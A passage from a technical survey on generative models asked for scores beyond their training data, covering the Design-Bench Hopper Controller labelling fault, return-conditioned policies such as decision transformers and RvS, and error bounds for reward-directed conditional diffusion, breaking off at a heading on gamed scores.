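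Trabucco and colleagues defend the best-of-128 rule by arguing that engineers test a batch of designs and use the best. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but it adds 128 simulator tests to a task that was meant to have none. If only 2% of a method's candidates beat the dataset, a batch of 128 has a 92% chance of containing at least one that does. COMs, however, came close to their best score on this task with only 55 candidates, while plain gradient ascent needed about twice as many to reach its own, lower best. The tables lack a useful comparison with 128 noisy copies of the best stored networks. Zeng's team used this kind of test to expose the weight generators in their audit.

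### Stored returns that disagree with the simulator

A more basic fault in the dataset is that its return labels don't match how the stored networks perform. In *Generative Pretraining for Black-Box Optimization*, Mashkaria, Krishnamoorthy and Grover (2022) ran the networks through the benchmark's own simulator test, and the highest return was 787, not the labeled 1,362. They also ran the ten networks with the highest labels 20 times each, and the averages clearly didn't match the labels.

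Some of this gap would appear even in a sound dataset. The ten highest labels are likely to include lucky episodes, so new episodes will usually go worse. But luck doesn't easily explain the drop in the overall maximum. Running 3,200 networks once more gives 3,200 new chances of a lucky episode, and the new maximum should be about as high as the old one. (If Mashkaria and colleagues averaged several episodes per network here, luck could explain part of the drop.)

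The labels also look odd because only six of the 3,200 are above 725, the middle of the range. A single PPO run that learned to hop well and kept it up for the last third of its training would have contributed over 30 good checkpoints. Either no run did this, or the labels don't reflect what the networks can do.

Mashkaria and colleagues dropped the task, and most later work did the same. *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2023), *Guided Trajectory Generation with Diffusion Models for Offline Model-based Optimization* (2024) and *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) all left it out, and the last of these calls the problem a bug in the implementation. Excluding the task was the right decision for ranking methods, but it means that newer generators that take a requested score, including the diffusion model meant to improve on MINs, have no result on the only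 Design-Bench task that involves generating network weights.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *ROMO*, went looking for the cause and found a normalisation error. Normalising means rescaling each weight by its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the dataset:

w̃ = (w − μ)/σ

Normalising the weights is a routine step, and it is important on this task, where plain gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse without it. According to Chen and colleagues, whoever labelled the dataset ran raw weights through a version of the simulator test designed for normalised ones.

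The arithmetic isn't spelled out, but a test like this would normally undo the normalisation before building the policy, computing σ·w̃ + μ from each normalised weight w̃. Given a raw weight w, it would compute σ·w + μ instead. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, a raw weight of 0.5 would become 0.2. Since every weight would be altered this way, the stored return would belong to a different network from the one stored with it.

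### What the fault does to claims of beating the dataset

A score above 1 in the table comes from comparing a candidate's return in the simulator with a stored label. If the two were produced by different procedures, the comparison means little, and it matters which of them was wrong. Chen and colleagues blame the labels in their main explanation. But in the caption of their scatter plot, they write that the simulator test wrongly gives mediocre scores to the networks with high labels, which would mean the test is at fault.

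If the labels were wrong and the simulator was right, the best stored network has a true return of about 787, or 0.55 on the rescaled range. COMs and gradient ascent then beat the dataset by even more than they seemed to, CMA-ES also beats it, and Bayesian optimisation matches it. MINs still fall short, with a return of 628. But 787 is low enough that a candidate could beat every stored network by standing still and collecting the survival bonus.

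If instead the simulator test was altering the weights, the labels may be right, but every score in the table is for a distorted version of the network that the method submitted. Neither the 2,707 for COMs nor the 628 for MINs could then be compared with 1,362. The tables may also have come from an earlier version of the benchmark without the fault, since nobody seems to have rerun them. The claims that COMs doubled the best return in the data and that MINs fell short of it are therefore both unproven.

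Suppose the labels were wrong in the way described above, so that each one is the return of a network with weights σ·w + μ instead of w. A generator that learned this dataset perfectly and was asked for a return of 1,300 would produce weights that reach 1,300 only after the same distortion. Without it, they might reach 200. More data with the same fault would not help, because the generator would still be learning the returns of the distorted networks.

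The safeguard in MINs would not catch this error, because the evaluator was trained on the same labels and would also predict 1,300. The extra weight on high scores makes the problem worse, because the labels differ most from the simulator at the top of the range, where only six labels cover the whole upper half. COMs also depend on the labels, both to train the evaluator and to choose where to start gradient ascent. If COMs really did reach 2,707, that is possibly because the low and middling labels were roughly right and still useful.

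### Results on the relabelled data

Chen and colleagues relabelled all 3,200 networks with a corrected test. Most of the returns were still low, but they argue that this is a real property of the data and doesn't justify dropping the task, which is valuable because it has so few examples for so many dimensions.

The ROMO paper's own experiment with the new labels sets a different task from the original benchmark. It starts from the 128 worst networks, which have an average return of 144, and keeps 26 of the 5,126 weights fixed. Each method adjusts the other weights for 250 steps to raise its evaluator's score, and the simulator tests the networks from the last ten steps. ROMO compares each network with similar stored ones to make its predictions more reliable. The better version of ROMO reached a best return of 1,657, averaged over five runs. Plain gradient ascent reached 1,443 and COMs 1,139.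 A fourth method, from *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2022), reached 763.

COMs thus scored below plain gradient ascent, the reverse of the original table. Chen and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, because COMs lower the predictions for unfamiliar networks, which a search starting from bad networks has to pass through to reach good ones. But the standard deviations for the top three methods were between 700 and 950, so five runs are too few to establish the order. The average return of the generated networks also hardly differed, falling between 270 and 295 for every method, so the high figures again come from a few exceptional networks.

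It is unclear whether any of them beat the relabelled dataset, because Chen and colleagues don't state its new maximum. They also left out generators that take a requested score, which can't easily keep chosen weights fixed. There appear to be no results from 2025 or 2026 on the corrected labels for any method.

The half-and-half split in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* would suit the missing experiment. With corrected labels, a generator could train on the worse 1,600 networks and then be asked for returns above their maximum. The other 1,600 would show that such weights exist. Testing every generated network over several episodes, and reporting the median as well as the best, would show how the typical network's return changes as the requested return rises.

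## Decision transformers asked for returns above their data

Return-conditioned policies take the desired return as an input and choose actions to match it. They don't generate weights, but researchers have tested them outside their training range far more thoroughly than any weight generator. These tests include the experiment that Hopper Controller lacks, in which researchers ask a model with a fixed training set for higher and higher returns.

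### From a desired return to a series of actions

Upside-down reinforcement learning, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, trains such a policy on stored episodes. The pseudocode in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) picks a random moment in an episode and adds up the rewards from there to the end. The policy learns to predict the action taken at that moment from the state, this sum and the number of steps left. When the policy runs, the program subtracts the reward just received from the desired return after each step, and reduces the number of steps left by one.

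The decision transformer, introduced in 2021, applies the idea to a fixed dataset. It represents an episode as a sequence

g₁, s₁, a₁, g₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s_t is the state, a_t is the action and g_t is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. A transformer learns to predict each action from the most recent part of this sequence. The user then sets g₁, and the program computes g_{t+1} = g_t − r_t after each reward r_t. A request for 4,000 becomes 3,997 after a reward of 3.

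RvS, short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", uses an ordinary small network instead. It sees only the current state and the average reward still wanted per remaining step,

ω_t = g_t / (H − t + 1)

where H is the maximum length of an episode.

### Past the best return in the data

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the two models on walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, using three datasets from D4RL, a public collection of recorded episodes. The "medium" dataset has a million steps from a policy about a third as good as an expert. "Medium-replay" contains episodes from a policy's training up to the medium level, so most of them are poor. "Medium-expert" combines a million steps from the medium policy with a million from an expert.

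Nguyen and colleagues requested returns above the training range from both RvS and the decision transformer. RvS continued to perform well on the medium and medium-expert data, but on medium-replay its achieved return dropped quickly once the requested return passed a certain point. The decision transformer's achieved return stayed steady on all three datasets.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, provide a separate set of measurements for RvS. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, and they requested 70, 90 and 110. These are the average scores over five training runs:

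| Dataset | Request 70 | Request 90 | Request 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 43 | 37 | 25 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 41 | 47 | 27 |
| Walker2d, medium | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 65 | 69 | 106 |

Half-cheetah is another running robot. When the data include expert episodes, asking for a higher return produces one. On the other datasets, it makes little difference or lowers the return, although the walker2d medium-replay scores vary widely between runs.

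A model can be steady without performing well. Nguyen and colleagues also requested the expert's return from both models and averaged the scores over ten training runs. On half-cheetah medium-replay, RvS scored −0.4, slightly worse than random, and the decision transformer scored 34.5. On walker2d medium-replay, RvS scored 54.0 and the decision transformer 53.4, so the large difference in the plot, which shows only one run, mostly disappears in the average at that request. On hopper medium-replay, RvS scored much higher, 87.7 to the decision transformer's 56.4.

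### Merging the request with the state

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the decision transformer's performance held steady because the model could ignore the requested return. A transformer's attention layers set how much each token contributes to the prediction. The requested return has its own token, so the attention layers can give it little weight and predict the next action mostly from the states and past actions. These are often enough, since 20 steps of skilled walking already indicate that more will follow.

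To test this, they built a version that joins the state and the request into one token at each step, so attention can't drop the request without also dropping the state. Averaged over ten training runs, this version's achieved return depended strongly on the request and fell quickly for requests outside the training range. The original model's return therefore seems to stay steady because the model doesn't respond to the request. This steadiness appears as saturation on a plot of achieved against requested return, and it is not evidence that the model can do better than its data.

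The experiment doesn't show exactly how the original model ignores extreme requests. Transformers usually rescale each token to a standard size, so a very large request in its own token would look much like any other large request, which would also produce a flat curve. In a merged token, the same rescaling would shrink the information about the state. Measuring the attention on the request token would help distinguish the two explanations.

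RvS may have an additional handicap, because it divides the return still to be earned by the steps remaining, so the requested rate rises when the robot falls behind. Suppose the best stored episode earns 4,000 over 1,000 steps, and a user requests 6,000. The initial request is 6 per step. If the robot earns 4 per step, then with ten steps left it must still earn 2,040, or 204 per step, which is about fifty times the rate in the best stored episode. This can't be the whole explanation for the collapse, because the merged-token transformer also degrades, and it doesn't divide by the remaining steps.

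### Training on inflated requests

Nguyen and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. The first part gives good episodes more weight in training, using a scheme adapted from Kumar and Levine's model inversion networks. The second directly addresses out-of-range requests. It takes the best 5% of stored episodes, raises their return labels by a random amount to at least the dataset maximum, and trains the policy to take the same actions as before.

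In the robot experiments, the inflated labels extend about 3,460 points past the highest return in the data. If that return is 4,000, an episode that earned 3,900 gets a random label between 4,000 and about 7,460. This trains the policy to imitate the best episodes when asked for any return in that span. Without this training, RvS's behavior doesn't level off when the requested returns are extreme.

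When the request was the expert's return, the remedy raised RvS's average score over nine datasets from 64.6 to 76.5, or 18%, and the decision transformer's from 66.7 to 71.9, or 8%. About 70% of the total gain for RvS came from the three half-cheetah datasets, where it had done worst. On half-cheetah medium, reweighting alone lowered RvS's score from 16.2 to 4.0, while inflated labels alone raised it to 40.7, so most of the benefit there comes from preventing a collapse in the score.

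A user could also prevent the collapse by capping every request at the dataset maximum. Nguyen and colleagues object that no single cap suits every dataset. On walker2d medium, for instance, RvS did best when asked for 80% of the maximum. They also argue that a cap rules out extrapolation, whereas their method only discourages it.

### Seaquest and Qbert

The developers of the decision transformer reported that on some tasks, such as the Atari game Seaquest, they could usefully request more than the best return in the dataset. They concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate. They list requested returns of 1,450 for Seaquest and 2,500 for Qbert, another Atari game, each about five times the best return in the data. Nguyen and colleagues made the same requests of RvS with their remedy and reported returns much higher than the best in the data on both games.

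Their own table casts doubt on both claims, because it includes behavioural cloning, which copies the stored actions and takes no requested return. On this scale 100 is a professional player's score:

| Method | Qbert | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| RvS | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| RvS with the remedy | 19.1 | 1.4 |
| Decision transformer | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Behavioural cloning | 17.3 | 2.1 |

If a score of 1.4 on Seaquest is much higher than the best in the data, so is behavioural cloning's score of 2.1, which can't be the result of requesting a high return because behavioural cloning isn't given a target return. The decision transformer scores 0.4 higher than behavioural cloning, but that difference is no larger than the decision transformer's standard deviation over three runs.

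Plain imitation is unlikely to beat the best episode it imitates by a wide margin, so the dataset maximum and the test scores may be in different units. Atari agents commonly learn from clipped rewards, which count every gain as 1, while each hit in Seaquest is worth at least 20 game points. If the dataset maximum is a sum of clipped rewards and the test scores are in game points, the comparison is as unreliable as the one between stored labels and simulator returns in Hopper Controller. This is a conjecture, but anyone could check it using the public dataset. Until someone does, Seaquest is weak evidence that out-of-range requests work.

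### When a requested return is achievable

The guarantee that Brandfonbrener and colleagues give for return conditioning depends on more than α, the minimum probability of the requested return in the data. Even with a perfect model and unlimited data, the environment must also be nearly deterministic, meaning that a step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most ε. And the request must fall by exactly the reward received after each step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of H steps, the average shortfall is then

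requested return − achieved return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

If ε is 0 and α is above 0, the policy gets the return the user requests. The guarantee weakens quickly as the environment becomes more random and episodes get longer. For ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 in an episode of 10 steps. At 100 steps the bound is 120, which is more than the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

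Sometimes only an out-of-range request, which the theorem doesn't cover, would produce the better action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which a good first action leads to higher rewards only after a long series of other good choices, which the policy behind the data rarely makes. Requests favour the worse first action unless they exceed H/2, and for H = 20 fewer than one stored episode in ten billion earns that much. Methods that estimate the value of each step separately don't need the whole series to appear in one episode.

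### Requests that select luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling task to show why near-determinism is required. The player takes one action per episode. A safe action always earns a reward of 1. A small gamble earns 1 half the time and otherwise loses 6, so it loses 2.5 on average. A large gamble sometimes wins too, but loses 5 on average. The stored episodes contain all three choices equally often.

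Among the episodes with a return of exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third the small gamble. A policy asked for 1 copies these proportions and earns

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

on average. More data would not help, because the selection keeps the gambles that paid and leaves out the identical ones that lost. Asking for more can make matters worse. If the large gamble pays 5 when it succeeds, every episode with a return of 5 used it, and a policy asked for 5 loses 5 on average. This request lies inside the training range and the policy imitates the data perfectly, yet the result is the worst possible.

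In the experiment, the decision transformer's best average return across all requests was −0.02. Paster and colleagues then replaced the return labels using a method called ESPER, which groups episodes by what the player did, not by how chance events turned out, and labels each episode with its group's average return. With these labels, the same model reached 1. In a version of the puzzle game 2048, the new labels raised its win rate from 57% to 81%, while the ordinary decision transformer did no better with 5 million frames of data than with 250,000. Paster and colleagues also prove that a policy of this kind reliably achieves a goal only if reaching the goal gives no information about how chance events turned out.

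Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a more favourable account of imitating success. Suppose each episode simply succeeds or fails. A policy that copies the actions from successful episodes has

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

where π₀ is the policy behind the data, Q(s, a) is its chance of success after action a in state s, and V(s) is its average chance of success from s. If two equally common actions succeed 20% and 80% of the time, the new policy chooses them 20% and 80% of the time, and its success rate rises from 50% to 68%. If they succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, it rises only from 50% to 50.005%.

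Russo proves that exactly imitating a policy's successes never lowers the success rate. This imitation is equivalent to choosing the best policy within a limited distance of the old one, with the limit set by the variation in the data. Russo calls the method conservative because rare actions stay fairly rare, and the policy hardly changes when the choice of action hardly affects success. But the proof assumes that the old policy sometimes succeeds, so it doesn't cover a level of success that never occurs in the data.

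The guarantee also depends on "success" meaning what the user cares about, and it can stop meaning that when the return threshold is high. Russo's example has 100 slot machines with payouts between 0 and 1. One pays 0.9 on average and rarely pays much more or less, while the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold for success helps at first, since the good machine pays over 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for a typical volatile one. But the good machine pays over 0.99 only about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for a volatile one, so a policy that imitates only plays that paid over 0.99 would avoid the best machine.

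### The best return that the data support

Even when outcomes don't depend on chance, return conditioning struggles with stitching, which means combining the good parts of different episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this difficulty the central limitation of decision transformers. Suppose one stored episode earns 8 before reaching a doorway and 2 after it, and another earns 1 before the doorway and 8 after. A request for 10 reproduces the first episode. The best combination would earn 16, but that return is above the training range.

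At each step, R²CSL, a method by Liu and colleagues, requests the highest future return that any stored episode earned from the current state. In the example, it requests 10 at the start and follows the first episode. At the doorway, an ordinary decision transformer would request the remaining 2, but R²CSL requests 8 and switches to the second episode, for a total of 16. This is 6 more than the best stored return, and every request was within the range of the data.

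R²CSL can still miss a good combination of episodes. If the first episode had earned 5 before the doorway instead of 8, its total would be only 7. R²CSL would then follow the second episode from the start and earn 9, although combining the two could earn 13. Liu and colleagues prove that looking several steps ahead can remove this limitation.

In a robot task no state occurs twice, so R²CSL has to estimate the highest supported return. One version trains a network to predict the value that 99% of future returns from similar states fall below. The right percentage depends on how rare the good episodes are. In a small maze, 95% was high enough when one in ten stored episodes reached the goal, but not when only one in a hundred did. Across nine D4RL datasets, R²CSL scored a total of 602, while RvS scored 524 with the best of its three fixed requests. A version built on the decision transformer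 improved its total only from 673 to 688.

R²CSL still selects for luck. In the gambling task, the highest return in the data comes from a successful gamble, so R²CSL would request that return and gamble. Its theory for stochastic environments compares the learned policy with an ideal version of the same method, which would also gamble.

### How far the analogy with weight generators goes

Return-conditioned policies and weight generators learn the same kind of inverse, from a score back to whatever produced it. They differ in ways that matter for extreme requests:

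| | Decision transformer | Weight generator |
|---|---|---|
| Output | one action at a time | all the weights of a network |
| Request | falls with every reward | stays fixed while the network runs |
| Feedback during the task | new states and rewards at every step | none to the generator |
| Chance | affects each stored episode | affects return labels, hardly affects a classifier's score on fixed images |
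| Other inputs | recent states and actions | starting weights and partly denoised weights in G.pt, almost nothing in GoGePo and UDRLPG |

Neither kind of model has any guarantee for out-of-range requests. Russo's result carries over to weight generators, since choosing a network from a collection is a single decision with a great many options. A generator that sampled perfectly from the stored networks that succeed at a task would have a higher average success rate than the collection. It would still produce only networks of the kinds already there. (A hypernetwork with one output per request doesn't sample like this, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.)

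The gambling problem carries over wherever a policy's label is the return from a single episode, as in GoGePo and Hopper Controller. Suppose policy A always earns 280, while policy B earns 400 one time in ten and 100 otherwise, for an average of 130. If B's only recorded episode earns 400, its weights enter the collection with the label 400. The generator then learns to produce B when asked for 400. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

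Weight generators have an easier remedy than ESPER, because researchers can rerun a stored policy under the same conditions and average its returns. If each label were an average over ten episodes, B would match A's 280 only about one time in 7,000. Rerunning an image classifier on the same test gives the same score, so luck can affect that score only through the choice of test images.

A weight generator receives its request before the generated network starts, so the growing mismatch between the request and the remaining time doesn't arise. R²CSL's way of beating the best example doesn't carry over either, because it depends on changing the request halfway through an episode. A generated policy reacts to each new state, but the generator can't correct the weights in response, so wrong weights affect every action until the episode ends. Weight generators that learn in a loop do get feedback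 between episodes, and decision transformers can too. *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) describes one that runs new episodes and adds them to its training data with hindsight labels, much as UDRLPG does with policies.

The most speculative comparison is whether a weight generator can ignore its request. G.pt has other information to use, especially the partly denoised weights in the last steps of sampling. If it behaves like the decision transformer, it should produce ordinary finished networks when the request is extreme, which fits its apparent saturation on MNIST. In GoGePo and UDRLPG, the request is the only input that distinguishes one policy from another. A generator that ignored it would produce the same policy for every request, and training would penalise that heavily. These hypernetworks should therefore behave more like RvS and get worse when the request is far out of range.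 Nobody has tested either prediction by changing how a weight generator receives its request, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the merged token.

Their remedy would be easy to try on UDRLPG. After the loop ends, the best stored policies could be given inflated return labels and the generator trained a little longer. Extreme requests should then produce policies close to the best ones found, provided those policies are similar enough that averaging them works, as they probably are within one UDRLPG run. Doing this during the loop could be counterproductive, because the generator would learn to respond to a request for 20 more than the best return as if it were a request for the best return. In GoGePo, the higher request worked slightly better.

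## How error grows with the requested reward in conditional diffusion models

Researchers gave return-conditioned policies higher and higher requests and found the point where the requests start to do harm. In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) instead calculate how a diffusion model's error can grow with the requested reward. Their model takes a desired reward a and generates x, a list of D numbers. The list could describe an image, a protein or, in principle, a network's weights, although they did not test weights.

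### The setting

The method starts with a large set of n₁ unlabelled examples and a smaller set of n₂ examples with noisy reward labels. It fits a reward model to the labelled examples, uses it to pair each unlabelled example with a predicted reward, and trains a conditional diffusion model on these pairs. The user then requests a reward and draws samples.

Predicted rewards give some protection against luck, because a single lucky episode shifts the fit only slightly. But errors in the reward model affect every label.

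The theory assumes that the data lie exactly on a flat subspace with d dimensions, usually far fewer than D, and follow a Gaussian distribution within it. The reward has the form

f(x) = θ·x_∥ + h(x_⊥)

where x_∥ is the part of x within the subspace and x_⊥ is the part outside it. The reward rises steadily in the direction θ. The function h is a penalty, zero on the subspace and more negative further away. Yuan and colleagues have cases such as proteins in mind, where a design that breaks the rules of biology easily becomes unstable.

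*Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is the extended journal version of this work. The two papers treat the sign of h inconsistently, so the bound below follows the restatement in *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024).

### Three ways to fall short

With high probability, the average reward of the generated samples satisfies

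a − average reward ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃

E₁ comes from the reward model. Suppose the true reward rises by 1 per unit of distance, but the fitted model predicts a rise of 1.1. A request for a reward of 2 then moves the sample 1.82 units, and a request for 10 moves it 9.1 units, so the shortfall grows from 0.18 to 0.9.

E₂ is the diffusion model's error within the subspace. High rewards are rare in the training data, so the model learns to remove noise less accurately for those rewards.

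E₃ is the penalty for leaving the subspace. The model learns the subspace from data and gets its angle slightly wrong, an error that matters more the further a sample moves.

| Source of error | Growth with the request a | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model (E₁) | nearly flat, then in proportion to a | more labelled examples, roughly as 1/√n₂ |
| Poor coverage (E₂) | in proportion to a, then to a² | more unlabelled examples, as 1/n₁^(1/6) |
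| Leaving the subspace (E₃) | in proportion to a² for large a, if the penalty is the squared distance | more unlabelled examples |

Halving the bound on E₁ takes about four times as many labelled examples, while halving the bound on E₂ takes 64 times as many unlabelled ones. Chen, Mei and colleagues nevertheless write that the reward model's error often dominates. That is plausible when labels are scarce. But G.pt's developers measured every checkpoint's score and needed no reward model, so only the diffusion errors would remain.

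The guaranteed reward is the requested reward, a, minus the three errors. Two of these errors can eventually grow quadratically in a, so the guarantee rises, peaks and then falls as a increases. This doesn't prove that the achieved reward also falls, because a model can do better than its guarantee.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the training data lie along a horizontal line, and a point at position u along the line and height v above it has a reward of u − 5v². The best training example is at u = 3, on the line, so its reward is 3. The diffusion model has learned a line that tilts upward by 5.7 degrees, and a request for a moves the sample a distance a along this tilted line. The sample ends up at u = 0.995a and v = 0.1a, with a reward of

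0.995a − 0.05a²

| Requested reward | Height above the true line | Achieved reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.0 | −0.1 |

Any request between about 3.7 and 16 yields a higher reward than the best training example. A request for 20 does worse than a request for 1 because the penalty rises from 0.05 to 20, although the tilt is the same.

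Halving the tilt moves the peak from a request of about 10 to about 40 and raises the best achievable reward from 4.9 to about 20. More data can reduce the tilt, but the guarantee improves slowly. In the theorem by Yuan and colleagues, the bound on the squared angular error shrinks as 1/√n₁, so halving the bound on the angle takes 16 times as many examples.

### The phase shift

Yuan and colleagues report that E₂ changes from linear to quadratic growth at a certain request, which they call a phase shift. Leaving out constants, their bound is

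E₂ ≤ S(a) · a · ((d²D + D²d)/n₁)^(1/6)

S(a) compares the model's denoising error on examples with reward a to its average error on the training data. The paper can calculate it only in a special case, where the variation of the data within the subspace is known. The main text gives S(a) as the larger of a and d, which puts the shift at a = d. But the proof first obtains the larger of a and √d, then loosens √d to d.

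√d is the natural threshold because of how a sample's length depends on its reward. If the data have unit variance in each of the d directions, a typical example has a squared length of about d. Examples with reward a have an average squared length of a² + d − 1, because the reward fixes one coordinate at a and leaves the rest to vary. With d = 16, this average is 16 for a reward of 1, 31 for a reward of 4 and 115 for a reward of 10. A request well below √d = 4 therefore requires a sample of ordinary length, while one far above it requires a sample much longer than most in the training data.

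The shift is in the formula for the bound, so the model's behaviour need not change abruptly there. The threshold is also not the edge of the training range, because it depends on the number of dimensions, while the best reward in a collection also depends on the number of examples.

The bound is useful for showing how error grows with the requested reward a, but not for estimating how large the error is. In a simulation with D = 64, d = 16 and 65,536 unlabelled examples, the last factor is about 1.04. If the hidden constants equal 1, E₂ can be larger than a even before multiplying by S(a). Sampling at random from the data would give an average reward of zero, a shortfall of exactly a, so in that case the theorem does not guarantee a better result than ignoring the request. Reducing the factor to 0.1 would take about 80 billion examples.

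Even where the bound is small, it does not guarantee samples that beat the best training example, which is much harder than beating the average. For a version with human preferences as labels, Li and colleagues show that requesting a reward slightly above the data's average can produce samples at least as good as that average, assuming ample unlabelled data and a negligible penalty for leaving the subspace.

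### Simulated data and images

Yuan and colleagues used the same penalty in their simulation as in the example above, five times the squared distance from the subspace. As the requested reward increased, the average achieved reward at first rose almost in line with it, then fell. Samples generated for higher requested rewards also lay further from the subspace, and their rewards varied more.

The best of 65,536 examples in this simulation would typically have a reward of about 4.3. Neither paper compares the achieved rewards with the best in the data, so the reported rise does not establish that the model exceeded it. The fall is also less surprising because the researchers built the penalty into the simulated reward. It supports their calculation but can't show that real data behave the same way.

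In a test that relied less on the assumptions, Yuan and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion and an artificial reward that happened to favour colourful scenes. They trained a second network to predict this reward and requested values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Higher requests raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between it and the true reward. As the requested value rose, the pictures became more colourful and then visibly worse.

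These requests affected the images differently from those given to G.pt. At each denoising step, the program pushed the image in the direction

(1/σ²) · (a − μ(x)) · ∇μ(x)

where μ(x) is the predicted reward and 1/σ² sets the strength of the push. If the current prediction is close to zero, a request for 16 pushes about eight times as hard as a request for 2. An unattainable request never stops pushing, so the sampler keeps looking for changes that raise the prediction, including changes that exploit its errors.

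### The Decision Diffuser on Hopper

Li and colleagues also tested the Decision Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates trajectories rather than weights. Given a desired return, it generates a series of states for the Hopper robot to pass through, and another network predicts the actions that lead from each state to the next. The training data combined medium- and expert-quality episodes.

The achieved return, averaged over ten episodes, rose with the requested return up to 320, then fell. The theoretical maximum was 400, so no training trajectory exceeded it.

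This decline starts below the maximum, so it is weaker evidence about out-of-range requests than it first appears. Li and colleagues don't report the best return in the dataset. If the best episode earned 320, the decline began right at the edge of the training range, but if some expert episodes earned 380, requests between 320 and 380 were within that range and already made results worse.

The scale is also unclear, because Hopper returns elsewhere reach into the thousands. Perhaps the 400 is a discounted return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of 4 per step would add up to at most 400.

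Li and colleagues see the result as support for their theory, in which requesting a higher reward also moves the output further from the training data. But the return alone doesn't show how much each of the three errors contributed. The model might have generated movements that the robot could not perform, which would resemble leaving the subspace, or the network that chooses actions might have failed on unfamiliar states. Measuring how far the generated trajectories were from the training data would help distinguish these possibilities.

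### Do network weights fit the assumptions?

The theory's picture of a flat subspace is hard to apply to weights because a network's hidden units can be reordered. If a network has two hidden units with incoming weights of 1 and 3, swapping the units gives an equivalent network with weights of 3 and 1. The midpoint between these networks has weights of 2 and 2, so its units are identical. Any flat subspace that contains both good networks also contains this midpoint.

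A linear reward would have to rate the two good networks and their midpoint equally, because the two networks have the same reward and a linear function's value at the midpoint is the average of the two. The same applies to an MNIST network with ten hidden units. Averaging its weights over all orderings of those units gives a network with ten identical units, which can do no more than a network with one. A linear reward would score this network as highly as the original, so a reward that is linear across all orderings can't measure how well a network reads digits.

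The assumption is more plausible for networks whose hidden units are in matching order. The units in UDRLPG's policies probably are, because the policies descend from one generator. DeepWeightFlow's version for large networks even confines its output to a flat subspace. In G.pt, the starting weights indicate which order to use, so the outputs from a single start may lie close to one subspace even though the whole collection does not.

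Loss is also far from linear in the weights. A linear reward has no maximum, while a loss can't fall below zero. Moving the weights in a helpful direction reduces the loss at first, but going too far usually raises it again.

The penalty also suits network weights poorly. If a pixel at the edge is black, with a value of zero, in every MNIST image, the weights attached to it can change without affecting the output, but other changes of the same size could ruin the network. Better networks may also lie outside the subspace of the training data, but the theory assumes that leaving the subspace never helps.

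Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance*, drop both the subspace and the linear reward. They require a smooth distribution of examples at the requested reward, and a reward that always lies between −L and L. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the expected shortfall is proportional to

T(a) · L · n^(−β/(D + 1 + 2β))

where n is the number of labelled examples, β measures smoothness and T(a) plays the same role as S(a). For the 7,960 weights of an MNIST network and β = 2, halving this bound would require multiplying the data by about 2 to the power of 3,982. The bound also can't make impossible requests achievable. If a is greater than L, the shortfall is at least a − L, however much data there is.

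### What the theory would predict for G.pt

If G.pt behaved like the model in the theory, requests slightly beyond the best training loss would give better networks, and more extreme requests would give worse ones. Its results on MNIST appear to level off instead, but this doesn't contradict the theory, because quite different requests give similar results near the peak of a curve. In the two-dimensional example, requests for 8, 10 and 12 achieve 4.8, 4.9 and 4.7, which would look like a plateau to anyone who tested only those three.

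A request for a loss of 0 may also be less extreme than it sounds. If the best training loss is about 0.18, then 0 is only about 0.18 below a range that extends up to 2.3, but on a logarithmic scale it is infinitely far away. The theory requires a scale on which performance changes linearly with the weights, and nobody has established one for G.pt.

In the theory, the average sample moves in proportion to the requested reward a, so it keeps moving as the request grows. G.pt's output could instead plateau, either because its encoding of the request is bounded or because it largely ignores extreme requests.

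Requesting impossible negative losses, such as −0.5, −1 and −5, would be a stronger test. If the weights barely changed, the theory would not describe G.pt. If they kept moving steadily in one direction while the networks got worse, G.pt's behavior would be closer to the two-dimensional example. Poor performance alone would not confirm the theory, because G.pt's encoding of an unfamiliar request could also cause it.

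## What an extreme score selects for, and what the generated network pursues

The errors that Yuan and colleagues calculate arise because a generator learns from limited data. Now suppose a generator samples correctly from the networks that have any given measured score, even one far outside its training range. An extreme request can still produce a bad network, because the measured score can differ from the performance the user cares about.

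### One gamed score in 10,000

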